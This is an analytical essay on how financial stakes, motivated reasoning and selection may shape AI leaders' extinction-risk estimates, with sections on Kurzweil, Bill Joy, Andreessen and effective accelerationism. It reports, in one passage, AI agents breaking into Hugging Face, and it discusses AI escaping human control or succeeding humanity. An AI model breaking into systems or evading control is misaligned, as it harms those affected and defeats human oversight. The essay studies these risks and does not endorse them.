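The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments. She argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be rational, and reach it only if they can build a case that would persuade an impartial observer. Their desire affects which memories and arguments they look for and how hard they examine unwelcome evidence. In one of her own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but men showed no such difference. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious.

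On Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, evidence limits how far people can fool themselves. But the evidence about AI risk is so open to interpretation that an intelligent person can build a respectable case for 2% or for 50%, which leaves plenty of room for wishes to influence the estimate. A leader's sincerity doesn't rule out bias, because motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning to the person doing it. Kunda's experiments don't show how far a stake worth billions would move someone's estimate.

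Medicine has better evidence on the size of such effects. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion favouring the product, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 1.51. If 60% of studies with other funding favoured a product, that ratio would imply about 80% of sponsored ones. Standard checks of research methods did not explain the gap, since the sponsored studies did about as well on most of them and better on blinding. The bias may come from decisions those checks don't cover, such as testing a drug against a weak competitor. Each decision can look defensible, much as Kunda's account would predict.

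The review gives good reason to suspect interested experts in general, but its ratio can't be applied to p(doom). The ratio describes how often studies reach a favourable conclusion, so nobody can convert it into percentage points to add to Amodei's estimate. Medicine also has independent studies to compare with the sponsored ones, but everyone who runs a leading AI company has an interest in the outcome. Finally, p(doom) is an estimate of harm, and the review's evidence on harms was weak. The ratio for favourable findings about harms was 1.37, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with no effect.

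A drug company also clearly benefits from the conclusion that its drug works, but it is less clear whether an AI company benefits more from a low risk estimate or a high one. People argued loudly about this in September 2026.

### Coxon's claim about private fear

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race because they trusted no rival to act responsibly. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

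If this is accurate, it is direct evidence of strategic speech, and Coxon was well placed to hear such conversations. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he later told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity." But he named no executives in his original posts and gave no private estimates to compare with the public ones. Amodei has been saying 10–25% in public since 2023. Someone who holds that view could easily sound more frightened over lunch than in an interview without hiding anything.

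Coxon's departure also fits selection. By his own account he left because he was worried, and each departure of this kind leaves the remaining staff a little less worried on average. He had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his shares to vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he gave up money by leaving when he did. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* notes that he still owns OpenAI shares, but he was at least as critical of OpenAI. All this is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right about the risk or about what his former bosses privately think. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to win would lead to.

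### Hubinger and Marks, who stayed

Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply agreeing with Coxon. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

This rules out the strongest form of selection, in which nobody who sees a serious risk works at a lab. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that polls machine-learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is higher than both, but it should be lower if selection leaves labs with unusually relaxed staff. However, he is one person, and leading alignment research attracts people who worry about alignment.

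Hubinger's reply also shows that a senior employee can publicly state an alarming number and keep working at Anthropic, at least for a while. That counts against the idea that everyone there softens their views, though executives who speak for the company may still do so. It doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because someone whose salary depends on Anthropic might say "more than 10%" when he would have said 30% as a university professor.

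His reasons are also relevant to the timeline-driven account, because his worry is at least partly about speed. He considers the risk from present models low but worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was "happening faster than we thought."

Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, also confirmed much of what Coxon had written. Posting in a personal capacity, he said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees usually own more shares, so if money were lowering people's estimates, they should be less concerned than junior employees. Together with Coxon's claim, Marks's observation suggests that the people who speak for the companies are among the most worried and the most careful about how they sound.

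But other explanations are possible. Senior people see unreleased models and internal test results before others do. Those who joined Anthropic early chose a small company whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, so they may have been more worried from the start. And another million dollars matters less to someone who is already rich. Marks was also giving his impression of his colleagues rather than survey results, and people probably talk about their fears more freely to a safety researcher than to someone in sales.

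Marks said he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely. This suggests a subtler kind of selection, in which people stay away if they think both that the risk is high and that joining wouldn't reduce it. In an interview for Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Geoffrey Hinton said a worried person can work for a company that cares more about safety than its rivals and hope it gets there first, or can try to slow everyone down. Hinton favours slowing down. People who join presumably have more faith in safety work, and the same faith keeps Amodei's estimate moderate. AI companies could therefore end up with leaders who are confident that careful developers can reduce the risk, even if nobody has deceived themselves or the public.

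Coxon, Hubinger and Marks were also answering one another, and all three had worked at the same company, so their statements are not independent. A July letter is broader evidence, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed it to call for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, though the signatories were self-selected. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic objection. She thinks claims like Hubinger's are unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute them, according to the Russian newspaper MK's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026). Insiders' statements can be evidence of what they believe, but those beliefs still need support from arguments that outsiders can examine.

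### The charge that alarm is marketing

Other critics think commercial interest pushes the estimates up. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the two companies' stock listings, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of people refusing technology, argued in NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that talk of existential risk makes AI sound ultrapowerful, which helps companies that need immense investment. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, made a similar charge in 2023, before the listings, when many researchers and company heads signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. She called the statement a "publicity stunt" that would attract funding, according to The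 Independent's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction labelled ‘publicity stunt’*.

Anthropic's timing in 2026 gave critics some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In July it ran a television advertisement during a World Cup match in which a voice asks who will hit the brakes if AI gets out of control, just before a cut to a cemetery. Playtech.ro's *Creatorul Claude sugerează într-o reclamă că AI-ul ar putea ucide omenirea* reports that Altman at first thought it was a parody. The advertisement ends with a message of hope in hard questions, so Anthropic seems to be selling its carefulness more than the danger, although a reputation for carefulness is worth more to a company if people think the product is dangerous.

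The September statements are harder to explain as marketing. Coxon had no Anthropic shares to promote. After her remark, Hall pleaded with investors not to put money into a company with such values. *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, quotes George Arison, the head of the dating app Grindr, who suspected that the warnings might be a way to win investors. He also said he had told some of his engineers to stop using Anthropic's technology because of them. In the same week, Altman put off OpenAI's listing until at least 2027, calling this an "ill-advised moment" because of everything happening with safety.

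Altman had also called the risk of extinction "very low" in July. If alarm helps sell shares, he passed up an easy advantage, and if reassurance does, Amodei passed one up. A single commercial motive therefore can't explain both men's statements. Attributing the difference to their companies' brands would require a separate account of each brand, and the theory would then predict much less.

Critics also accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to bring about regulation that would shut out smaller competitors. Anthropic denies this, according to *DI artėja prie Nobelio premijos lygio* in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. Strict rules could well help the biggest companies, but Amodei's proposals would also let regulators block Anthropic's own models.

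### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public prospectus of 26 October is a different kind of evidence, because securities law requires companies to disclose what could go wrong. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" shared this concern, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also acknowledged that because commercial success depends on having the best models, capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

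The list of risks fills 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The length means little by itself. Jay Ritter, who studies stock listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. They have good reason to, since investors may sue over a danger that a company left out. Warnings in this part of a prospectus also carry no probabilities, and Anthropic's cover losing key staff as well as the end of humanity.

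If Anthropic thought extinction was a selling point, it could have emphasized it in its 335-page S-1 filing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the filing closely, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that it mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. This fits Coxon's claim about softened language better than it fits Hall's suspicion. However, the founders' letter to investors does connect power with danger by describing AI as "so powerful" that people can use it for ill as well as good.

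Anthropic's shares ended their first day of trading 17% above the offer price. The warnings didn't scare investors off, but that doesn't mean they helped. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and MIT fellow, told Channel 4 News, partly in jest, that buying the shares felt like catching "the last plane out of Saigon," a last chance to make money before something worse happened. For investors who think like that, the warnings may be a reason to buy.

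### The critics' own interests

People who dismiss the warnings have commercial interests too. Jensen Huang, who has called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense," runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. Brad Gerstner, who accused Coxon of "ridiculous hyperbole," heads an investment firm. Clément Delangue compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change. He runs Hugging Face, which Nvidia was buying at the time.

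Safety organisations have the opposite incentive. They raise money and gain influence when people are frightened, and a researcher who has spent fifteen years on alignment would find it painful to conclude that the problem was never serious. Anyone who discounts Amodei's estimate because he owns shares should also discount the estimates of these organisations and researchers.

Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and he is a major investor in Anthropic. About two weeks after the listing, he told the BBC that he expected human extinction within the next few years unless people prevent AI from escaping human control, according to HotNews.ro's *Avertisment al unuia dintre principalii investitori ai companiei Anthropic*. He wants a moratorium on training new models, which would probably reduce the value of his shares. His financial interest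 clearly didn't determine his estimate, though his long commitment to reducing existential risk might have influenced it.

### How much to discount an interested estimate

A selfish reason for believing something doesn't show that the belief is false. Amodei's argument that researchers can learn alignment by studying each model in turn would be just as good if he owned no shares. But a conflict of interest should make us trust his judgement less where we can't check the argument ourselves.

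A made-up example shows how much a commercial stake can weaken an expert's reassurance. Suppose you think the true risk is equally likely to be high or low. A disinterested expert would call it low in 80% of cases where it is low and 20% of cases where it is high, so if she says "low", you should be 80% confident that it is low. An executive with a stake would say "low" in 95% of cases where it is low and 70% of cases where it is high, so if he says it, you should be only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58% confident. His stake makes his reassurance very weak evidence that the risk is low, but it is still not evidence that the risk is high.

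If the same executive said "high," your confidence that the risk is high would rise to 86% (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05)), because he would be speaking against his interest. Hubinger's statement deserves this extra weight if Anthropic benefits from low estimates, but less if Hall is right that alarm attracts investors.

The three mechanisms also affect the timeline-driven account differently. If Coxon is right that the leaders privately think the risk is far higher than they say, they are short-timeline pessimists who talk like optimists, and they fit the account. If motivated reasoning has lowered their estimates, they are sincere optimists, but nobody knows what they would have concluded without a company to run. In both cases, they are no longer clear examples of people who weighed the evidence, expected AGI soon and saw only moderate danger. Selection weakens the counterexample less, because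 a leader who was always hopeful, and founded a company partly for that reason, is still a real exception to the account, though his case is little evidence of how common such people are.

Even if commercial interest ruled out the lab leaders as counterexamples, that wouldn't show that expected dates drive risk estimates. Suppose Amodei would put the risk at 40% if he had no stake in Anthropic. His estimate would be higher because he had no stake, while his expected date would be the same. If he thought alignment was extremely hard, he might still say 40% even if he expected AGI in 2050.

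The leaders' dates may need discounting as well. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and investors are more likely to fund spending on that scale if they think very powerful AI is close. The leaders also have a reason to call the risk manageable, because that helps to justify building the technology at all. Without the incentive to attract funding, they might expect AGI decades later, in which case they wouldn't count as short-timeline optimists.

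## Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045 and why they are hopeful

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, first predicted in 1999 that AI would reach human level by 2029. He now works for Google, so he has some stake in AI's success, but he chose the date before anyone was raising billions of dollars for AGI and has kept it ever since. His hope depends less on careful developers than Amodei's does, and more on the idea that people will merge with the machines.

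### What he predicts

Kurzweil predicts that in 2029 an AI will pass a valid Turing test, which he equates with human-level intelligence, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (2017). In a Turing test, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He now also calls this milestone AGI. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* reports that Kurzweil, responding to Musk's prediction of 2026, thought people would see things that reminded them of AGI that year but wouldn't be convinced until 2027 or later. He had told Science Friday in 2024 that AGI would probably arrive before 2029, though he saw no reason to change his prediction.

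In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045 and described it as a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability." He expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In a Q&A about the book, he added that technical progress would by then be too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In 2017 he said that people would multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. By 2024 his figure was a millionfold, according to PC Gamer, though he still gave the date as 2045.

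By the ten-year definition, Kurzweil has had a short timeline only since 2019. His forecast date was thirty years away when he first gave it and twenty-four years away in 2005, but it was early by the standards of the time. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Kurzweil quotes, wrote in 1997 that many veteran AI researchers found a few centuries more believable.

### From computing power to a date

Kurzweil gets his dates by estimating how much computation the human brain does and then projecting when that much computation will be cheap. One estimate comes from Moravec's work on the retina. The part of the retina that processes images detects about ten million edges and movements a second, and Moravec thought a computer would need about 100 instructions to match each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that part of the retina, so matching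 the whole brain would take roughly 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second. Kurzweil got a similar figure from a model of how people locate sounds, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. He used 10¹⁶ to be conservative.

A personal computer in 2005 could do a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. Kurzweil projected that one would reach 10¹⁶ by 2025, doubling in speed about every ten months. He thought specialised chips and the idle capacity of other computers on the internet could bring this forward, so that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by about 2020. He allowed about another decade for the software, which he expected researchers to develop largely by scanning the brain and working out what each region does. This put his forecast at the end of the 2020s.

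For his forecast of the Singularity, Kurzweil compared all the computing power added in a year with the combined power of human brains, which he estimated at 10²⁶ calculations per second.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculations per second for $1,000** | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| **Yearly spending on computing** | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| **Calculations per second added that year** | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
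| **Compared with all human brains** | Equal | A billion times as much |

Kurzweil didn't think machines equalling humanity in the early 2030s would be a profound enough change to count as the Singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that it is unclear why a billionfold improvement should mark the event, or why the changes of the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive. The date also depends on growth speeding up. The table shows a billionfold improvement in under fifteen years, but at the average pace he projected for 2005 to 2025, it would take about 26 years, which would put the Singularity in the late 2050s.

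His estimate of the brain's computing power matters much less. Kurzweil calculated that if it were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, and if it were a billion times too low, about 21 years later. But this calculation covers only hardware. A fast computer doesn't think like a person until someone works out how to program or train it, and we can't predict from the price of computing how long that will take. Developers didn't build today's leading models by copying the brain region by region. AI could therefore reach human level in 2029 without confirming his reasoning about software.

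### Merging with the machines

In 2005 Kurzweil expected microscopic robots to enter the brain through the bloodstream and connect it to computers. The machine part of a person's intelligence would double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, so the machine part would be the larger one by the 2030s. AI would reflect human values, he wrote, "because it will be us." People would have no rival species to fear because they would be part of the new intelligence.

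Part of this reassurance comes from Kurzweil's definition of "human," which includes machine intelligence that derives from human civilization, even if it isn't connected to anyone's brain. By that definition, an AI that killed every biological human could still be part of human civilization. Merging makes people safer only if living people are joined to the most capable AI early enough.

Kurzweil's own dates make it doubtful that people could merge with AI in time for it to protect them. In 2005 he expected people to have software running in their brains in the 2020s, around when AI reached human level. A more recent interview summary on the Lifeboat Foundation website puts his date for high-bandwidth connections between brains and AI in the mid-2030s. His date for human-level AI hasn't moved, so AI could be smarter than people for five years or more before they can merge with it, and they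 would need some other protection during that time. He also thinks AI will "necessarily soar past" human level once it gets there, and he projected that $1,000 of computing would match about a thousand brains by 2030.

Merging with machines in time might not keep people in charge either. If the biological and machine parts of someone's mind start out equally powerful and the machine part doubles in power every year, the biological part will account for less than 0.1% of the total after ten years. Kurzweil accepted that a "postbiological" era would eventually follow, and could only hope that human values would remain influential.

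### His other reasons for hope

Kurzweil expects the new intelligence to spread widely. He says information technologies start out expensive and unreliable but become cheap and work well within about a decade. His example is AIDS drugs, which once cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year and by 2005 cost about a hundred dollars in poor countries. He also expects many separate groups to develop AI in small steps, and he thinks AI is most likely to take on widely shared human values if an open market tests each step. Later accelerationists share this faith in markets, but customers can reject an AI only for faults they notice. Wide access would make it harder for one company or government to dominate, but it would also give dangerous abilities to more people.

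He also takes comfort from how people have handled earlier dangers. Scientists sequenced the SARS virus within 31 days of the outbreak, which helped health authorities contain it. Genetic engineers paused some of their work in the 1970s and adopted safety guidelines, and Kurzweil knew of no accidents in the thirty years that followed. Computer viruses had remained mostly a nuisance because defenders responded quickly. But these cases are weaker evidence that people can handle AI. Kurzweil says people can't rely on trial and error when a mistake could end civilization, and that the safeguards he favours for nanobots work only because nanobots aren't intelligent enough to get around them.

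Kurzweil expects enormous benefits. He cites an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas that preventing 99% of medical problems would raise life expectancy to over a thousand years. Benefits on this scale could justify taking a large risk without making it any smaller, as in Bostrom's calculation.

### What he concedes about the danger

Kurzweil devoted a long chapter of his 2005 book to the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and AI. He thought terrorists could already engineer a virus that threatened humanity's survival. He also thought self-replicating nanobots might later destroy most living things within weeks, or in about ninety minutes if they had first spread unnoticed around the world.

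Kurzweil expected each new technology to provide a defence against the previous one. Nanobots would stop engineered viruses, and AI would stop hostile nanobots. The only such defence he could suggest against hostile AI was a "yet more intelligent AI," which might be hostile too.

Kurzweil's broader strategy was to encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, in the hope that AI would absorb these values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he wrote. He knew of proposals by Eliezer Yudkowsky, once a similarly hopeful singularitarian, for making AI friendly by design. But he thought no purely technical strategy would work, because a greater intelligence would always get around measures devised by a lesser one. Many people with very high risk estimates would agree, but he is more hopeful than they are, largely because he expects people to become part of the greater intelligence.

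Kurzweil still acknowledges the uncertainty. In a 2024 New York Times interview, which the NZ Herald republished, he said that if a machine is thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain, "we can't anticipate what it is ..."

In his 2005 chapter, Kurzweil quoted other people's odds of nuclear war, including President Kennedy's reported estimate of 33–50% during the Cuban missile crisis. But he gave no probability of his own for an AI catastrophe. He wrote only that he expected constructive uses of the new technologies to dominate, which is consistent with a risk of either 2% or 40%.

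### Bill Joy's opposite conclusion

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast and was frightened by it. Joy (2000) traced his unease to the day in 1998 when they talked in a hotel bar and Kurzweil gave him a preliminary manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy expected human-level computing power in about thirty years and feared that he was helping to build "the technology that may replace our species." He called for "relinquishment," which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

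In *Promise + Peril* (2000), Kurzweil replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response. He also called giving up technological progress "economic suicide" (MIT Technology Review, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*). In his 2005 book, he added that only a totalitarian world government could enforce a broad ban, and that even this would probably fail. The least responsible people would continue the research underground, while responsible scientists would lose the tools they needed to develop defences. "This is a race, and there is no alternative," he said in the Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003).

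This is a serious argument against a broad ban, but like the lab leaders' version, it gives no reason to think the risk is low. The argument about defences is also strongest for viruses, because scientists can develop a vaccine without creating anything more dangerous than the disease, while the defence against a hostile AI might be another AI that people can't control.

Kurzweil and Joy were closer on policy than their debate suggested. Joy later told Kurzweil that he had never meant to call for broad relinquishment. Kurzweil agreed with Joy that scientists shouldn't publish the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens online. Kurzweil also supported a ban on machines that can replicate in the natural environment, with exceptions for a defensive "immune system" and for space probes.

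Kurzweil and Joy expected the same technologies at about the same time, yet Kurzweil stayed hopeful and Joy did not, so timelines can't explain their disagreement. But a nearer date does seem to have made Joy more worried. According to Kurzweil, Joy asked friends in science and technology whether the projections were credible, and was dismayed to discover how close the dangerous capabilities were.

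### If Kurzweil expected AGI in 2080

If Kurzweil had always expected human-level AI in 2080 instead of 2029, and nanobots, brain connections and everything else about fifty years later too, his argument about merging would be just as strong. He would see little value in fifty more years of technical work on AI safety, since he doubts that technical measures can restrain a greater intelligence. The world would also have to survive engineered viruses for longer before it had nanobots to stop them.

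If AI came later but Kurzweil's other forecasts held, the effect would be mixed. People might already have connected their brains to computers, so they could merge with AI as soon as it appeared, which would remove the most obvious weakness in his argument. But they would also have lived with nanobots for decades without the AI he was counting on to control them. He also projected that by 2050 $1,000 of computing would exceed the processing power of all human brains on Earth combined, so computers would be powerful enough by 2080 that the first human-level AI could become superhuman almost immediately.

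Kurzweil wants to live long enough for technology to let him live indefinitely, and he would be over 130 in 2080. A delay to that date would probably make him less hopeful, mainly because he and most people alive today would miss the benefits, but it would hardly change his view of how dangerous AI is.

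## Accelerationists and defensive accelerationists

Kurzweil gave a year for almost everything he hoped for. The accelerationists who came after him mostly give no year for AGI, and they can want it soon without expecting it soon. They also have very different reasons for thinking fast progress is safe enough. Marc Andreessen, an investor, thinks AI is a tool that can't want to hurt anyone. Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement called effective accelerationism, trusts growth and competition to select good outcomes. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, think training gives developers strong control over an AI's values. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up the technologies that protect people, and he is much more worried than the others.

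| | Date for AGI | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Andreessen** | None in 2023; said in 2026 that it had already arrived | No number, but he dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill people |
| **Verdon** | None in the movement's founding notes | No number |
| **Belrose and Pope** | Their argument doesn't need one | About 1% for extinction |
| **Buterin** | His argument doesn't need a particular year | Often quoted as about 10% |

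We can learn less from these people about whether timelines drive risk estimates, because we don't know when they expect AGI. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but might expect AGI in 2070 can't be counted as a short-timeline optimist.

### Andreessen's tool argument

Andreessen set out his view in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z, which backs AI companies. He argues that animals and people have drives because billions of years of evolution favoured the ones that fought to survive. AI did not evolve this way, he says. He describes it as mathematics and code that people build, own and control, with no goals and therefore no motive to kill anyone. He calls the fear that it will decide to do so a "category error" and says AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

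He also complains that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis and can't say how anyone would know that danger was near. He attributes much of their alarm to moral panic, and some of it to the salaries of professional AI safety researchers. His firm profits from AI, so money could also be influencing his views.

The weak step in Andreessen's argument is from "not alive" to "no goals." In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, another technology investor jokes that Andreessen's sentence on this point deserves a prize for packing so many questionable assumptions into so few words. Evolution produces goal-directed behaviour, and training might too. Developers now train agents to keep working towards an objective through long tasks and to find ways around obstacles. Whether such an agent "wants" anything in the way an animal does may not matter much, since a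 virus can kill people without wanting anything.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were code, and OpenAI owned them. Someone who accepts the tool argument could fairly call this a malfunction, in which the agents were doing a job people had given them and did it badly, as a faulty machine might. But that changes the question from whether AI has desires to whether its owners can stop it when it goes wrong, which Andreessen's premise about life and evolution doesn't help answer.

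He does accept that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but he thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI are the right response. Like Kurzweil, he thinks only an oppressive world government could enforce a ban. He thinks the greatest risk is that China, rather than the West, achieves global dominance in AI.

The 2023 essay contains no date for AGI, but Andreessen has since given one. In the spring of 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had become "as smart as a person" about three months earlier, according to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago'*. He said that 99% of the time it gave him better answers than almost any expert he could reach. His firm's summary of the interview, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), describes him as still believing that AI's long-term effects will be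 overwhelmingly positive, so he combines optimism with the shortest possible timeline.

Andreessen, though, uses "AGI" to mean a system that answers questions as well as a person, which is well short of one that could take over the world. Someone who believed that superintelligence had arrived three months ago might be less calm. Andreessen also expects the consequences of AGI to arrive slowly. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) summarizes his view that utopians and doomers both overestimate the pace of change, because a world of eight billion people is messy. In *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS, he said that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation.

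Andreessen thinks AI can never have goals, so moving his expected date for AGI by twenty years would barely change how likely he thinks an AI takeover is. Much the same is true of Yann LeCun, who also denies that AI would naturally want to dominate people. Timing matters to Andreessen's fear of China because it affects which country gets ahead. A twenty-year delay that affected both countries equally would leave that fear about the same, but one that affected only the United States would make it much worse.

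### Effective accelerationism and the trust in selection

The name effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a joke on effective altruism, but the argument behind it was serious. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into reducing AI risk. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the accelerationist movement's first announcement to a May 2022 post by an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos. *Forbes* later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the company Extropic (Reason, *Guillaume Verdon*, 2024).

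Verdon, writing as Jezos, and a co-author who goes by bayeslord published their reasoning in July 2022 as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Drawing on the work of the physicist Jeremy England, they claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy. In their account, life is one such arrangement, evolution improves it, and intelligence helps living things find more energy. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism directs resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilization. They argue that regulators who try to steer this system from above will fail, because their models are too simple for something so chaotic and they suppress the variety that lets it adapt. They conclude that people should leave decisions about AI to markets and help speed the process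 up.

They cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection to support the importance of variety. In their version, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to how much fitness varies within it. As an invented example, suppose half of the AI industry consists of cautious firms growing 10% a year and the other half of reckless firms growing 30%. The industry as a whole grows 20% in the first year. The reckless firms then hold about 54% of it, so it grows by nearly 21% in the second year, whereas growth would have stayed at 20% if every firm had grown at that rate.

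Average growth rose because the firms differed, as the theorem predicts, but the rise came from reckless firms taking a larger share. "Fitness" in the theorem means how fast something multiplies, which the mathematics does not connect to how well people fare. Selection produces good outcomes only where the things that grow fastest are also good for people. That is often true of consumer products, which have to please their buyers, but it is much less clear for an AI that might one day need no buyers.

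The step from physics to ethics is weaker still. Verdon and bayeslord say e/acc follows the "will of the universe," but what nature tends to do doesn't tell us what we should want. One reader replied beneath their notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body return its nutrients to the soil. Thermodynamics also gives even someone who wants to follow the universe's tendencies no reason to hurry. It can predict which way a reaction will go but not how fast, and chemists work hard to keep energetic reactions slow enough not to explode.

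Some e/acc supporters answer that resisting the process is pointless because the universe is more powerful than people are. This gives no reason for hope. Their argument against central planning is stronger. Regulators understand AI poorly, and firms that try different things will discover methods no committee would have thought of. This is a good reason to be suspicious of detailed rules that lock in one way of building AI, but it does not show that selection can deal with an irreversible disaster. Selection works only if some attempts continue after others fail, and none could continue after a failure that killed everyone.

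Verdon has kept to this view. In December 2024 *Reason* interviewed him about AI safety and decentralization, under a headline about whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI." In 2026 he debated Buterin, and a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarizes e/acc as the view that people should push progress forward as quickly as possible.

A later date for AGI would disappoint him because it would mean decades of lost growth, but it would not change his reasons for thinking that competition turns out well. Markets would select among AI systems by the same process in 2050 as in 2030, so the date does not affect whether that process is reliable.

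### When replacing humanity doesn't count as a catastrophe

Verdon and bayeslord also write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life." They think intelligence has to move into machines to spread to the stars, and that caring only about the human form will one day look like believing that the sun goes round the earth. They argue that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its offshoots.

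Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), has defended a version of this view that doesn't rely on thermodynamics. He thinks AI will probably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

People who hold this view can agree with the pessimists about what will happen and still give a low estimate of catastrophe, because they define catastrophe more narrowly. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI replaces humanity, and that in nine out of ten of those cases the machines are conscious and live well. The risk of catastrophe is then 30% if any replacement counts, but 3% if replacement counts only when the machines are not conscious or do not live well.

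Defenders of succession can fairly say that it need not be violent. If people gradually chose to become machines, as Kurzweil expects, or had fewer children over many generations and left the world to AI, nobody would have been killed. But this doesn't defend succession by an AI that takes control by force, and the happiness of the machines would do little for the people it killed. Our ancestors' extinction is also a poor parallel, since none of them could choose whether to build us.

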